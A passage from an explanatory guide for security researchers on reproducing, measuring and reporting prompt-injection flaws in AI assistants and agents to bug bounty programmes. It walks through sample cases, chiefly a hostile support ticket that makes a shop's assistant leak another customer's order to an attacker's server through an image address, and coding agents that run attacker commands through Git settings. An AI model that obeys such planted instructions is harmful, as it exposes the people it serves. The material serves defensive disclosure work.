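An attack's success rate also depends on the type of product. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts at an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

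### Google's first year of AI reports

By December 2024, Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in just over a year, and about one in six had led a product team to add a mitigation. Google said its staff sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. A recording of one successful attempt does not show how many attempts failed before it.

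When a reviewer's own attempts failed, Google could not tell whether the reviewer had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the effect "just happens about once every hundred times". More attempts can reveal a rare effect, but they don't help if the reviewer is testing the wrong model or settings. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce findings while protecting users' privacy.

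Google now asks for such details in reports of content issues, as SecurityWeek noted, but it is less specific in public about the evidence it expects for a bounty. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference in 2026, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo wrote that Google had learned how to structure the programme to give product teams "actionable information". Their abstract mentions no minimum success rate.

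### What a number of attempts can show

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that no attempt affects another. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
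|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 14 |
| 8% | 43% | 19% | 36 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

If an injection works 8% of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 43% chance of seeing it fail every time and may close a valid report. An attacker who exposes 50 people to the same text has about a 98% chance of at least one success. A reviewer would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing Google's once-in-a-hundred effect.

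A researcher who has seen some successes can estimate the true rate with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. If p̂ is the observed share of successes and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Eight successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 49% to 94% for the true success rate. Sixteen in 20 is also an 80% success rate, but the interval narrows to 58% to 92%. The simpler textbook formula is unreliable at the extremes. After ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

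The same reasoning limits what failed attacks can prove after a repair. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. Twenty failures in a row are strong evidence that something has changed if the attack used to work 80% of the time, but if it used to work 8% of the time, they would occur 19% of the time with no repair.

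A long run of failed attacks is also weak evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Willison (2026) wrote of one test that 6,000 failed attempts did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail.

### How success rates grow in practice

In published tests, success rates usually rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, describes repeating attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from each average single-attempt rate.

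| Model tested | Reported by | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The gap probably arises because an average hides differences between cases. If an attack works 10% of the time in half of the test cases and never in the rest, its average success rate is 5%, but even with unlimited attempts it can't succeed in more than half of the cases.

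*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for this situation. It assumes that each harmful request has its own success rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests with at least one success is approximately

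1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so extra attempts help slowly. With α at 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still resist.

A bug report normally concerns one attack under one set of conditions, which the simpler formula fits better. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that repeated attempts on one small open model were close to independent. The most effective type of attack worked about half the time, and the paper estimated a 99.6% chance that it would succeed at least once in ten attempts. Allowing for some dependence when the attacker resends a single prompt lowered the estimate to 93.6%.

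Attackers can also revise an injection that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With adaptation, the rate rose to about 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five. A weakness may therefore be much more dangerous than the low success rate of one wording suggests.

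### The case for and against OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI requires a hijack to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time" but does not specify a number of attempts. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has only a 59% chance of succeeding at least ten times in 20 attempts, so the same borderline finding could pass one test and fail the next.

The rule's main advantage is that it saves reviewers time. A reviewer who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of seeing a qualifying attack work at least once, and a researcher cannot submit one lucky screenshot and leave the reviewer to make hundreds of attempts. This matters more now that AI tools can "overwhelm teams with low-value reports", as Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* put it. A high success rate also makes it less likely that the model would have misbehaved without the attack.

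An attacker doesn't need to succeed half the time, because sending another email costs almost nothing and one success may be enough to steal a password. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to hijack an email assistant, the teams that eventually beat a defence first failed an average of 89 to 506 times, depending on the type of defence. The number varied widely between teams, but the averages show that some people will persist through hundreds of failures.

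A single threshold may also exclude some of the most harmful attacks. CAISI found a low success rate for the task of stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, but warned that the low rate was no reason to ignore the attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was only to change the model's answer, but on 8% of those where the goal was to change something in an application.

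Researchers can often improve a promising weak attack until it qualifies, as OpenAI could point out, but this rewards them for building a more dangerous attack when the weaker version might already have shown engineers what to fix. Failed attempts carry some risk for an attacker because a victim or a monitoring system may notice them, but that risk is small if a failed attempt just produces an ordinary summary of an email.

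The rule is better at limiting the queue of reports than at measuring danger. If 1,000 assistants read an attack that works on 5% of them, it would produce about 50 victims. A more reliable attack might produce fewer if it required each victim to do something unusual. A fairer rule would specify a minimum number of attempts and accept a lower success rate for more serious harm.

tianpan.co proposes that programmes ask whether a flaw works often enough to be worth an attacker's while at scale. The researcher would document the success rate over a set number of attempts, typically at least 20, and the reviewer would test that claim. In tianpan.co's example, an attack works 12 times in 50. OpenAI's threshold would exclude it, although the evidence that it works is strong.

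### A test protocol

The protocol below combines tianpan.co's proposal with practices from the experiments above. It assumes the programme permits repeated testing and the researcher uses only test accounts and invented data.

1. Define success as an effect that someone else can check, such as a test customer's invented order number appearing in the log of a server the researcher controls.
2. Finish developing the attack before starting the count.
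3. Choose the number of attempts in advance and complete them all. Twenty is a reasonable minimum, and 50 is better if early trials suggest a low rate.
4. Start each attempt in a fresh session, with the assistant's memory cleared and the test data restored.
5. Keep the user's request, the account type, the settings and the attack text the same throughout.
6. Alternate the attack with a harmless control: the same ticket or document without the hostile instructions.
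7. Record the result and time of every attempt, including refusals, errors and partial successes.
8. Note the model's name and version, the product's version and any visible settings. If the product hides the model's name, record that too.

The definition of success can greatly change the result. Nguyen and colleagues used three automated methods to judge the answers to their 50 repeated requests, and got success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%. The method that gave 100% counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was incoherent. Checking for an order number in a server log leaves much less room for interpretation.

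Counting the runs used to develop an attack makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 30%. There is a 62% chance that at least one will succeed six times or more, and reporting only that result would mislead the reviewer. CAISI avoided a similar error by developing its attacks on one set of user tasks and measuring them on another. Stopping the test runs as soon as the results look good causes the same kind of bias.

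A finding needs a control, which is the same test without the injection, because models sometimes do what an attacker wants without any attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one DeepSeek model met the attacker's goal in 10% of code reviews that contained no injection. The smaller model tested by Aljumaily and colleagues took unauthorised actions in 40% of harmless runs without a defence. If an attack succeeds in five of 20 attempts and the control in none of 20, the difference is fairly convincing, because if the injection made no difference, all five successes would fall in the attack group only about 2% of the time.

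Alternating the attack and the control also guards against an unannounced update, because if the vendor changes the model halfway through, the change affects both groups. A sudden run of failures after a certain time may mean the model was updated, and the reviewer can check that time against the vendor's records.

The record should make clear what each number counts. A public measurement by AVID (2026), a database of AI flaws, lists the model, its developer, the company running it and the date. The result, 20 out of 256 (7.8%), is described as a count of failures, but the 20 are labelled "passed". A reader could take it as either the share of attacks that worked or the share the model resisted.

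Fixed conditions help a reviewer reproduce the result, but the success rate under them may not reflect how often the attack would work on real users. A second set of attempts can vary the user's request and the earlier conversation, as Google does. The researcher should report the two success rates separately, because combining them would hide the effect of the conditions.

### Demonstrating the reliable step alone

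An attack on an AI product usually has an unreliable step, in which the model follows the hostile instructions, and a reliable one, in which the application carries out the model's request. The overall success rate is

P(model makes the request) × P(application carries it out, once requested)

Suppose the hostile ticket in the invented shop works in three of 20 attempts, or 15%. The shop's software may still have leaked the order every time the model output an instruction to do so. A reviewer who sees only the 15% may blame an unpredictable model and overlook a defect that is always present in the shop's own code.

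Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often a model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attack succeeded, using 156 attempts for each combination of model and defence. With no defence, the larger of their two models proposed the attacker's action in 86% of attempts, and the attack succeeded just as often. They then added a check outside the model that limited each task to the actions it needed. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attempts, but the attack succeeded in only 8%. The remaining successes all came from one task, in which the agent wrote false information in a report it was allowed to write. Both models were small and the attacks were fixed, so the percentages may not apply to other products, but the experiment shows that the application can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the model remains vulnerable.

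A researcher can often test the application's step without any injection. If the shop provides a test workspace with a staff account and invented customers, the researcher can sign in as staff and directly ask the assistant to display a harmless picture from a server the researcher controls. If the server records a visit every time the picture appears in the reply, the shop's display loads images from outside addresses without approval. The model may occasionally refuse to include the picture, so the researcher should count those attempts separately.

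The shop's engineers can remove the model from the test. They can save its output from one successful attack and feed that text to the display code again. The result should be the same each time, and they can repeat the test after changing the code.

The lookup tool is harder to test this way. Staff are entitled to look up any order, so a direct request for another customer's record may look like normal use. The researcher needs to show that the tool returns the record while the assistant is handling someone else's ticket and has no reason to need the record.

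Neither demonstration proves that an outsider can trigger the flaw. To prove that, the researcher needs to report at least one complete success that starts with the hostile ticket, along with the total number of attempts. The separate test shows the vendor which part of the result does not depend on chance. Pillar's report on Antigravity's file search was similarly strong because it isolated a defect in the tool.

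Under OpenAI's rules, the 50% condition applies to the whole attack, so a hijack that works only 15% of the time does not qualify, even if the application step is reliable. The researcher can still report a missing permission check to OpenAI's security programme.

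## What an actionable report contains

A report is actionable if the first reviewer can use it to reproduce the finding, judge the harm, name the team that should act, and identify an initial fix. This reviewer has probably never seen the feature and has a long queue of other reports, so counts and controls help only if someone new to the feature can use them.

Under its bounty guidelines, Apple pays only for the first "complete and actionable" report of a flaw, even if someone else reported the flaw earlier, so a hasty report can lose to a later, more complete one. Google rewards whoever first alerts it to the flaw. Microsoft also pays the first reporter, but may give something to a later one who adds information it did not have.

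### The parts of a report

| Part | What it helps the reviewer do | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Judge the harm | What the attacker gains, and from whom |
| Affected feature and version | Reproduce the finding | Product, feature, test dates, and the model's name if visible |
| Attacker and victim | Judge the harm | Who they are, what access they have and what the victim does |
| Preconditions | Reproduce the finding and judge the harm | Settings, account types and anything the attacker must know |
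| Source and sink | Name the team | Where the hostile text enters and which function does the damage |
| Numbered steps | Reproduce the finding | One action at a time, ending in a result anyone can check |
| Recorded results | Reproduce the finding | Successes, total attempts and controls |
| Security impact | Judge the harm | What the test showed, kept apart from what might follow |
| Why the recipient is responsible | Name the team | The missing check or filter, and who runs it |
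| Proposed repair | See a first repair | A specific change, and a way to test it |

The instructions for reproducing the problem need the most detail. Apple requires at least a concise, numbered list of steps. Microsoft's 2024 rules for its Copilot chatbot also asked for the conversation ID, which users could get by typing a short command. An ID is especially useful for a language model, because engineers can presumably look up the exchange that went wrong even if they can't reproduce it. Thacker advises researchers always to include screenshots and videos, but Google's engineers prefer a short proof of concept to a video explaining the consequences of a familiar web flaw. A recording is best used to show what the victim saw.

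Companies increasingly want researchers to demonstrate harm rather than predict it. The code-hosting service GitHub told researchers in May 2026 that a report is incomplete if they write that a flaw "could lead to" something but don't show that it does. Apple asks what the researcher observed, what they expected instead and which protection the attack bypassed. Stating the expected behaviour and the bypassed protection helps a researcher answer a vendor that calls the observed behaviour intended.

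How a report describes the victim's actions can also decide the outcome. GitHub treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the hostile content to an AI tool, and it applies similar reasoning to opening a crafted file. But it wants reports of attacks that get past a security control and affect people who never chose to trust the content. A report to GitHub should therefore say exactly what the victim did and why they weren't choosing to trust the attacker.

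Thacker tells researchers to explain why the company is responsible and to consider suggesting fixes. The explanation can be one sentence naming the check that would have prevented the harm even if the model had obeyed the attacker. Outside researchers rarely see the code behind an AI feature, so the fix they suggest will usually be a description of that check rather than a patch.

A complete report can still be short. GitHub asks for a brief summary, steps with evidence and a statement of impact, and warns that background material and AI-written filler obscure the finding. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, Google now prefers Chrome reports that contain only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to validate and route it, because its own tools can explain bugs and suggest fixes. For Android, however, Google strongly encourages researchers to propose patches.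 A report on a language model needs somewhat more than Chrome's minimum, since the reviewer may follow every step correctly and still not reproduce the bug. The full record of attempts can go in an attachment.

### Testing without touching real customers

Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts. Microsoft encourages them to create a few test accounts or trial tenants (separate company workspaces) to prove that one account can reach another's data. Microsoft forbids using these accounts to reach data that belongs to anyone else. The researcher should therefore own both the attacker's account and the victim's.

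Before testing the invented shop, the researcher should ask it for a test workspace with a staff login. Two customer accounts are not enough, because the attack begins when a staff member opens the ticket. On the live site, a real employee would open the hostile ticket, and one mistyped order number could expose a stranger's address. HackerOne advises companies to provide a resettable copy of the product filled with dummy data and to create test accounts in advance. It also recommends freezing non-critical updates during the test period, which removes one cause of inconsistent results. Without a workspace, the researcher can describe the suspected flaw and offer to test it with the shop's staff, but some programmes would close that report as theoretical.

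The researcher plants marker data in the victim's account, such as an invented order with a delivery name that appears nowhere else. If that name appears in the researcher's server log, the attack has carried data from one customer to another without leaking any real person's data. Apple also plants markers, called Target Flags, which a researcher can obtain only by defeating the relevant protection. Apple can quickly confirm reports that include a flag, and it pays for them before the fix is ready. The maker of an AI assistant could do the same with an invented customer record that no outsider should be able to read.

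The researcher should also keep other people's assistants from reading the hostile text. If it is on a public web page, the researcher should leave the page unlinked and delete it after the test. Collecting the test data on a server the researcher controls is safer than using a public logging service, which would give the data to another company.

Researchers should stop once they have shown the impact. They may repeat the attack on the same marker to measure its success rate, but they should not use it to collect more kinds of data or reach other systems. In Microsoft's example of a database attack, a researcher may prove that they have administrator access but may not then run commands on the server. If real customer data appears, Microsoft wants the researcher to stop and contact it. Microsoft also prohibits automated tests that generate heavy traffic, so anyone planning hundreds of attempts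 should ask first.

Greater harm earns a higher reward, so stopping early can seem to mean a smaller payment. Google tries to address this by asking researchers to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it. Its *Our Rewards Philosophy* explains that the company's panel starts from the most dangerous attack scenario it can think of. Under its rules on report quality, however, Google judges the impact the researcher actually reported, not a potential one. A researcher can satisfy both by demonstrating one unauthorised disclosure, then describing how an attacker could extend it and stating that this extension is untested.

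### One finding, two reports

Suppose a researcher has tested the support assistant in a workspace provided by the shop. A weak report might read as follows.

> **Title:** Prompt injection in your AI chatbot
>
> Your support chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection. The attached screenshot shows it ignoring its instructions. An attacker could use this to steal all customer data, take over accounts or run code on your servers. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list of risks for AI applications. The severity is critical. Please fix this as soon as possible.

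The strong report below concerns the same finding. It describes the ticket, but a real report would attach the exact text, which the reviewer needs to repeat the test.

This sample report shows that a customer can obtain another customer's name, address and purchases through a shop's support assistant. It covers ticket summaries in version 4.2, tested with default settings in the shop's test workspace on 9 and 10 November 2026; the product does not show which model it uses. The attacker files a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When a staff member opens it, the assistant looks up the victim's order and puts the details in the address of an image, and the staff member's browser sends them to the attacker's server when it loads the image. The victim does nothing, but the attacker must know or guess the order number; the two test orders had consecutive numbers. To reproduce the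 leak, the shop places an order as test customer B with the delivery name "Marker Heron 58", then files a ticket as test customer A with the text in attachment 1, which contains a complaint about a late parcel followed by the instructions. It opens the ticket as the test staff member in a fresh session, waits for the summary, and searches the test server's log for "Heron", repeating with new tickets for up to 20 attempts if the name is missing. The assistant should look up only A's orders, and the summary page should not contact outside servers. Instead, B's order reached the test server in 8 of 50 attempts (16%; 95% interval 8% to 29%), while the same ticket without the instructions leaked nothing in 50 attempts. In a separate test with no hostile text, the staff account asked the assistant to display a harmless image from the test server; the assistant included it in 19 of 20 replies, and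 the browser loaded it all 19 times. Attachment 2 lists every attempt, and attachment 3 is a recording of one success. An attacker could probably obtain other orders the same way, but this was not tested, and the attack changed no data. The shop is responsible for the repair because its software lets the assistant read any customer's order while handling A's ticket and loads images from any address. It can fix both without changing the model, by limiting the lookup to orders belonging to the customer who filed the ticket and loading images only from its own servers. It can test the image repair by sending the saved model output in attachment 4 to the display code. The reporter controls both customer accounts and the test server, and all orders are invented.

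The strong title names a result, which companies accept more readily than the technique named in the weak title. The weak report also doesn't rule out that the attacker was the only person affected. Programmes would usually treat a screenshot of a chatbot ignoring its instructions as a content issue, and many would close the report at that point. The strong report identifies a victim who did nothing and a staff member who did only what the job requires.

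The version and dates let the shop check whether an update has since changed the behaviour. The preconditions state that the attacker needs an order number, which counts against the finding. A reviewer would soon have discovered this, and mentioning it makes the rest of the report more credible. The order numbers are consecutive, which suggests that needing one is a small obstacle.

The report names the ticket form and the image, so the shop knows which software needs attention. A report about "the chatbot" might go to whoever writes the system prompt, who would probably add another instruction that the model might also ignore.

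The steps include the number of attempts a reviewer should allow. At a success rate of 16%, a reviewer who stopped after five attempts would have a 42% chance of never seeing the attack work, compared with about 3% after 20. The separate image test isolates the reliable part of the attack.

The weak report claims, without evidence, that an attacker could steal all customer data, take over accounts and run code. If the assistant has no tool for changing accounts or running commands, the shop can easily rule out the last two claims, and the reviewer may then doubt the first. The strong report claims one disclosure and marks the next step as untested. It leaves the severity rating to the programme and omits OWASP's ranking, which concerns AI applications in general and is not evidence about this shop.

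The shop could answer the weak report by blaming the model provider, but that is harder with the strong report, which identifies two faults in the shop's own software. The researcher has not seen the code, so the proposed repair may be wrong, but it gives the engineers a place to start and a quick way to check part of their work.

### What a better report earns

Google and Microsoft vary their rewards with report quality. Google pays 1.5 times the standard amount for an exceptional report and half for a poor one. A good report has several of the features described above, such as version numbers, reliable steps and a succinct demonstration of impact. An exceptional one also includes a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch or effective mitigation. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google uses the same multipliers in its AI programme.

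The table applies those multipliers to two of Google's AI rewards and sets them beside Microsoft's Copilot rewards from November 2024.

| Finding | Best report | Middle | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: rogue action in a flagship product | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Google: data exfiltration in a flagship product | $22,500 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Microsoft: Critical flaw | $30,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
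| Microsoft: Important flaw | $12,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

A report's quality could matter as much as the flaw's severity. Google can pay more for an exceptional report of data theft than for a good report of a rogue action. In Microsoft's 2024 table, the best report of an Important flaw earned as much as the poorest report of a Critical one. Microsoft has since changed these amounts.

These prices show what companies want from researchers, but they don't prove that a better report makes a fix more likely. A flaw with a simple cause is easier both to explain and to repair, so well-reported flaws might be fixed more often even if the quality of the report made no difference.

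*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) studied Google's bounty program after July 2024, when Google raised rewards by up to 200% for the highest-impact flaws. Google then received more high-value bugs. The study measured the effect of pay and was not about LLM findings, so it cannot show whether including a control or a proposed repair in a report makes a company more likely to fix a prompt injection.

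The policies that Piao and colleagues studied are more relevant to AI products but weaker evidence than the outcomes of individual reports. The companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws suggest that showing a flaw's impact and how to reproduce it deserves the most effort.

### How AI-written reports changed intake in 2026

AI has increased the number of valid reports as well as bad ones. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* (Financial Times, 2026) quoted one company whose submissions rose 76% in the year to March, while the share that identified legitimate flaws stayed at 25%. For every 100 reports the company had received before, its reviewers now had 44 valid ones to handle instead of 25, and 132 to reject instead of 75.

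GitHub, Apple and Google responded by restricting what researchers could submit or earn.

| Company | Restriction | Start | Remaining route | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Lower public rewards, and a limit on submissions from researchers without a track record | 27 July 2026 | Invitation-only programme | Invitation-only programme announced as permanent |
| Apple | Cap on each researcher's open reports, with a 30-day cooling-off period | June 2026 | Request for a higher limit | In force when reported in August |
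| Google | No product flaws accepted in its open-source programme | 1 October 2026 | Other Google programmes, including one that pays for security improvements | Paused, with an update due in early 2027 |

GitHub (2026) said it restructured its bug bounty in July to reduce a growing queue and concentrate on serious researchers. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invitation-only one. A medium flaw earns $2,000 and $7,500 respectively. Krčmář (2026) reported in *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb* that GitHub had cut its public rewards by at least half at every level. A researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low to qualify for an invitation.

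Most of the burden falls on newcomers, who get the lower rate even for an excellent report. Those below a threshold on HackerOne's Signal score, which measures their track record, also start with at most four submissions. Reporting a prompt injection that GitHub considers the user's responsibility uses up one of them. The limit still leaves room for a genuine first finding, and GitHub can answer reports sooner when it receives fewer.

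Apple's cap on security bug reports took effect in June and became public in early August. In a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, Apple said it made the change because of the growing volume of AI-generated submissions, and that researchers could easily request a higher limit.

The cap kept the Italian security start-up Bynario from submitting a serious finding through Apple's system. According to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), the company had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and Bynario estimated its black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. The security firm Bitdefender noted that Bynario had filed 13 reports with Apple across 2025 and early 2026. Apple has since received the details,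 but 9to5Mac credits the Financial Times' reporting with putting the two companies in touch.

An opinion piece in 9to5Mac argued that researchers shouldn't face a submission cap because attackers don't. The objection is reasonable, but an unlimited queue also delays urgent reports, because reviewers must first read everything that arrived earlier. A better criticism is that the cap ignores the quality of reports. Apple's guidelines already included a more selective measure. If someone repeatedly submits ineligible reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, but it makes an exception for a report that includes proof, such as a captured Target Flag. A similar exception to the cap might have allowed Bynario's report. Under the current rule, a researcher with several findings should submit the most serious first and request a higher limit before needing it.

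In March, Google began demanding stronger proof from people reporting flaws to its open-source bug bounty programme, complaining of reports that invented ways to trigger a flaw or had little security impact. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but Google, as quoted, asked only for "higher-quality proof". The stricter standard evidently did not reduce the load enough. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in the programme, which covers software such as the Go programming language, from 1 October. Google said the vast majority of the automated submissions were not valid.

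Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, pointed out that Google spent much of the year praising AI for making bug hunting more productive. The freeze affects good and bad reporters equally. Google still honours reports from before October, and may accept some flaws through its cloud programme if they affect cloud products. For other findings, researchers can use the Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. However, a researcher who can demonstrate a flaw but not fix it may now earn nothing. Google's AI bounty is a separate programme, so the freeze does not affect the usual route for reporting a prompt injection in Gemini.

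### Using AI to draft a report

None of these measures forbids researchers from using AI. GitHub welcomes its use if a person has verified and reproduced the finding, and it holds that person accountable for the report's accuracy. Apple objects to AI findings "without proper validation" and to lengthy AI-written descriptions.

Validation can remove most of an AI tool's findings. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A researcher who submitted the raw findings would have left the checking to the projects' volunteers.

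A researcher who drafts a report with an AI tool should supply the facts and use the tool only for wording and layout. The tool can shorten a summary or flag that step 3 mentions an account no earlier step created. It should not supply a version number, a severity rating or an untested consequence, because it may invent something plausible.

Before submitting, the researcher can match each factual statement in the draft to a log entry, a recording or a test result. The researcher should cut any statement without a match or clearly label it as untested. In the weak report about the shop, this check would have removed the claims about account takeover and running code. The researcher should then follow the finished steps exactly as written, in a fresh session, because an AI tool may have merged two steps or dropped a setting while tidying the text.

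The tested product's output needs the same scrutiny. Microsoft, for instance, excludes cases in which a chatbot's output only makes it look as if code has run.

When a researcher pastes the attack text from a prompt injection into an AI drafting assistant, the instructions in it can also influence that assistant. It is safer to give the assistant a description of the text and attach the original to the finished report as a separate, clearly labelled file. This may also help when the report is reviewed, since HackerOne's analysts use an AI assistant to summarise reports.

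## What counts as a fix, and what to do when a report is declined

If the shop accepts the strong report about its support assistant, it could respond in at least five ways and call any of them a fix. These responses differ in what they stop and in how anyone can check that they worked.

### Five responses to one finding

| Response | What the shop would do | What could still happen | How to check it |
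|---|---|---|---|
| Block one attack text | Reject tickets that contain the reported wording | A reworded ticket works as before | The code shows what the filter blocks; only trials show what it misses |
| Add a detector | Have a second model screen tickets for planted instructions | Some hostile tickets pass, and some honest complaints get stuck | Repeated trials |
| Retrain the model | Ask the model provider to train the model to ignore such instructions | The model still obeys occasionally | Repeated trials, and again after every update |
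| Require user approval | Make staff approve each outside image | A busy employee approves the wrong one | The code shows that nothing loads without approval; only trials show whether staff notice a bad request |
| Restrict the sink | Load images only from the shop's own servers | The model puts the data in a link, and someone clicks it | Reading the code and running an ordinary test |

Blocking the reported text is the quickest and weakest response. It makes sense for a few hours while someone is using that exact text, but an attacker can get around it by rewriting a sentence.

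A detector does more, but its effect is easy to overestimate. The attack in the sample report worked in 16% of attempts. If a detector caught nine in ten hostile tickets, and the ones it missed still worked 16% of the time, the overall success rate would fall to 1.6%. An attacker who filed 100 tickets would still have about an 80% chance of at least one leak. A researcher who retested the attack 20 times would see no leak 72% of the time and might conclude that the shop had fixed it.

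Retraining could protect every product built on the model, but the shop can only ask for it. The shop can require staff approval itself. This works best for rare actions, because staff who have to approve something on every ticket will soon stop reading the requests.

The image restriction is different because its effect doesn't depend on what the model writes. An engineer can read the rule and confirm it with the saved output attached to the sample report. The narrower lookup tool the report also proposed would do more, because the other customer's order would never reach the model and so couldn't end up in a link, although a hostile ticket could still produce a misleading summary.

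A report should propose a restriction that engineers can verify in code, if one would prevent the harm. The vendor can assign the work to a team, estimate it and confirm the result before closing the report, and the restriction will still hold when the model changes. Some products can't be restricted this way because people use them for the dangerous function, such as sending email. In that case, the researcher can propose an approval step or a detector, and specify the number of trials and the success rate that would count as an improvement.

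Later changes to code can undo a good fix. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running a command in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, before the user had said whether they trusted a project. A project's own Git settings could make that command start an attacker's program. The security firm Manifold found the same behaviour in a version released in June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic fixed it again within a few versions. An automated test before each release would probably have caught the returning bug, and the steps in a good report provide most of what such a test needs.

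### What is known about repair rates

The best public figure, though old, is that one in six early AI reports to Google led to a mitigation. In December 2024 Google described that rate as similar to the one across its wider bounty programme, which suggests AI reports fared no worse than others. But some of those mitigations may only have made an attack rarer. The rate for valid findings was probably higher, because the figure includes every report received, and many were about jailbreaks that Google had ruled out of scope.

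Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards across all its programmes, over 40% more than in 2024, but gives no repair rate. An invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year of AI bounties. The Tokyo hackers may have found more serious flaws, or Google may have paid more for similar ones, but neither explanation would show how many flaws Google repaired.

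A company can fix a flaw without paying for the report. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor's command-line coding agent that Manifold reported on 20 July 2026. A downloaded project could run any command on a developer's computer before the developer had agreed to trust the project. Cursor released a fix three days after the report, and six days after that it closed the report as "informative", the status for reports that need no action. Cursor's reasons were that the user has to open a project the attacker controls and that the report had not shown a way around Cursor's trust setting.

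This repair would not appear in a count of rewarded reports, and counting it as a patch might overstate what was fixed, because Cursor had only moved the command behind the trust prompt. According to Manifold, the command still ran outside the sandbox after approval, even for users who had turned the sandbox on.

Manifold's wider study of the Git-settings problem found eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of which still worked when Manifold published on 1 September 2026. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), vendors marked five of the eight reports as duplicates, meaning that somebody had already reported those flaws or the vendors had found them themselves. The eight flaws are too few and too similar to give a rate for the industry. A useful rate would measure the share of valid findings that still work on the current version after a fixed period, whatever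 the status of the report.

### When one flaw affects several companies

The same cases show how poorly knowledge of a flaw spreads among developers. Versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' code editors from 2021 had a similar flaw, which let a project's Git settings take effect before the user trusted the project. Five years later, seven AI coding agents had repeated the mistake. Manifold said the vulnerability was "not in the model", so reports to the companies' model teams would have achieved nothing, and each product needed its own change.

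An application developer should alert its model provider when the model's behaviour is unusual enough for the provider to act on. For example, the model may respond to a form of input that other models ignore, such as invisible characters, or attacks may suddenly succeed more often after a model update. The developer can often report this better than an outside researcher because it knows the exact model version and has logs of the failed attempts. It should remove customer data and reproduce the behaviour with a harmless instruction before reporting it.

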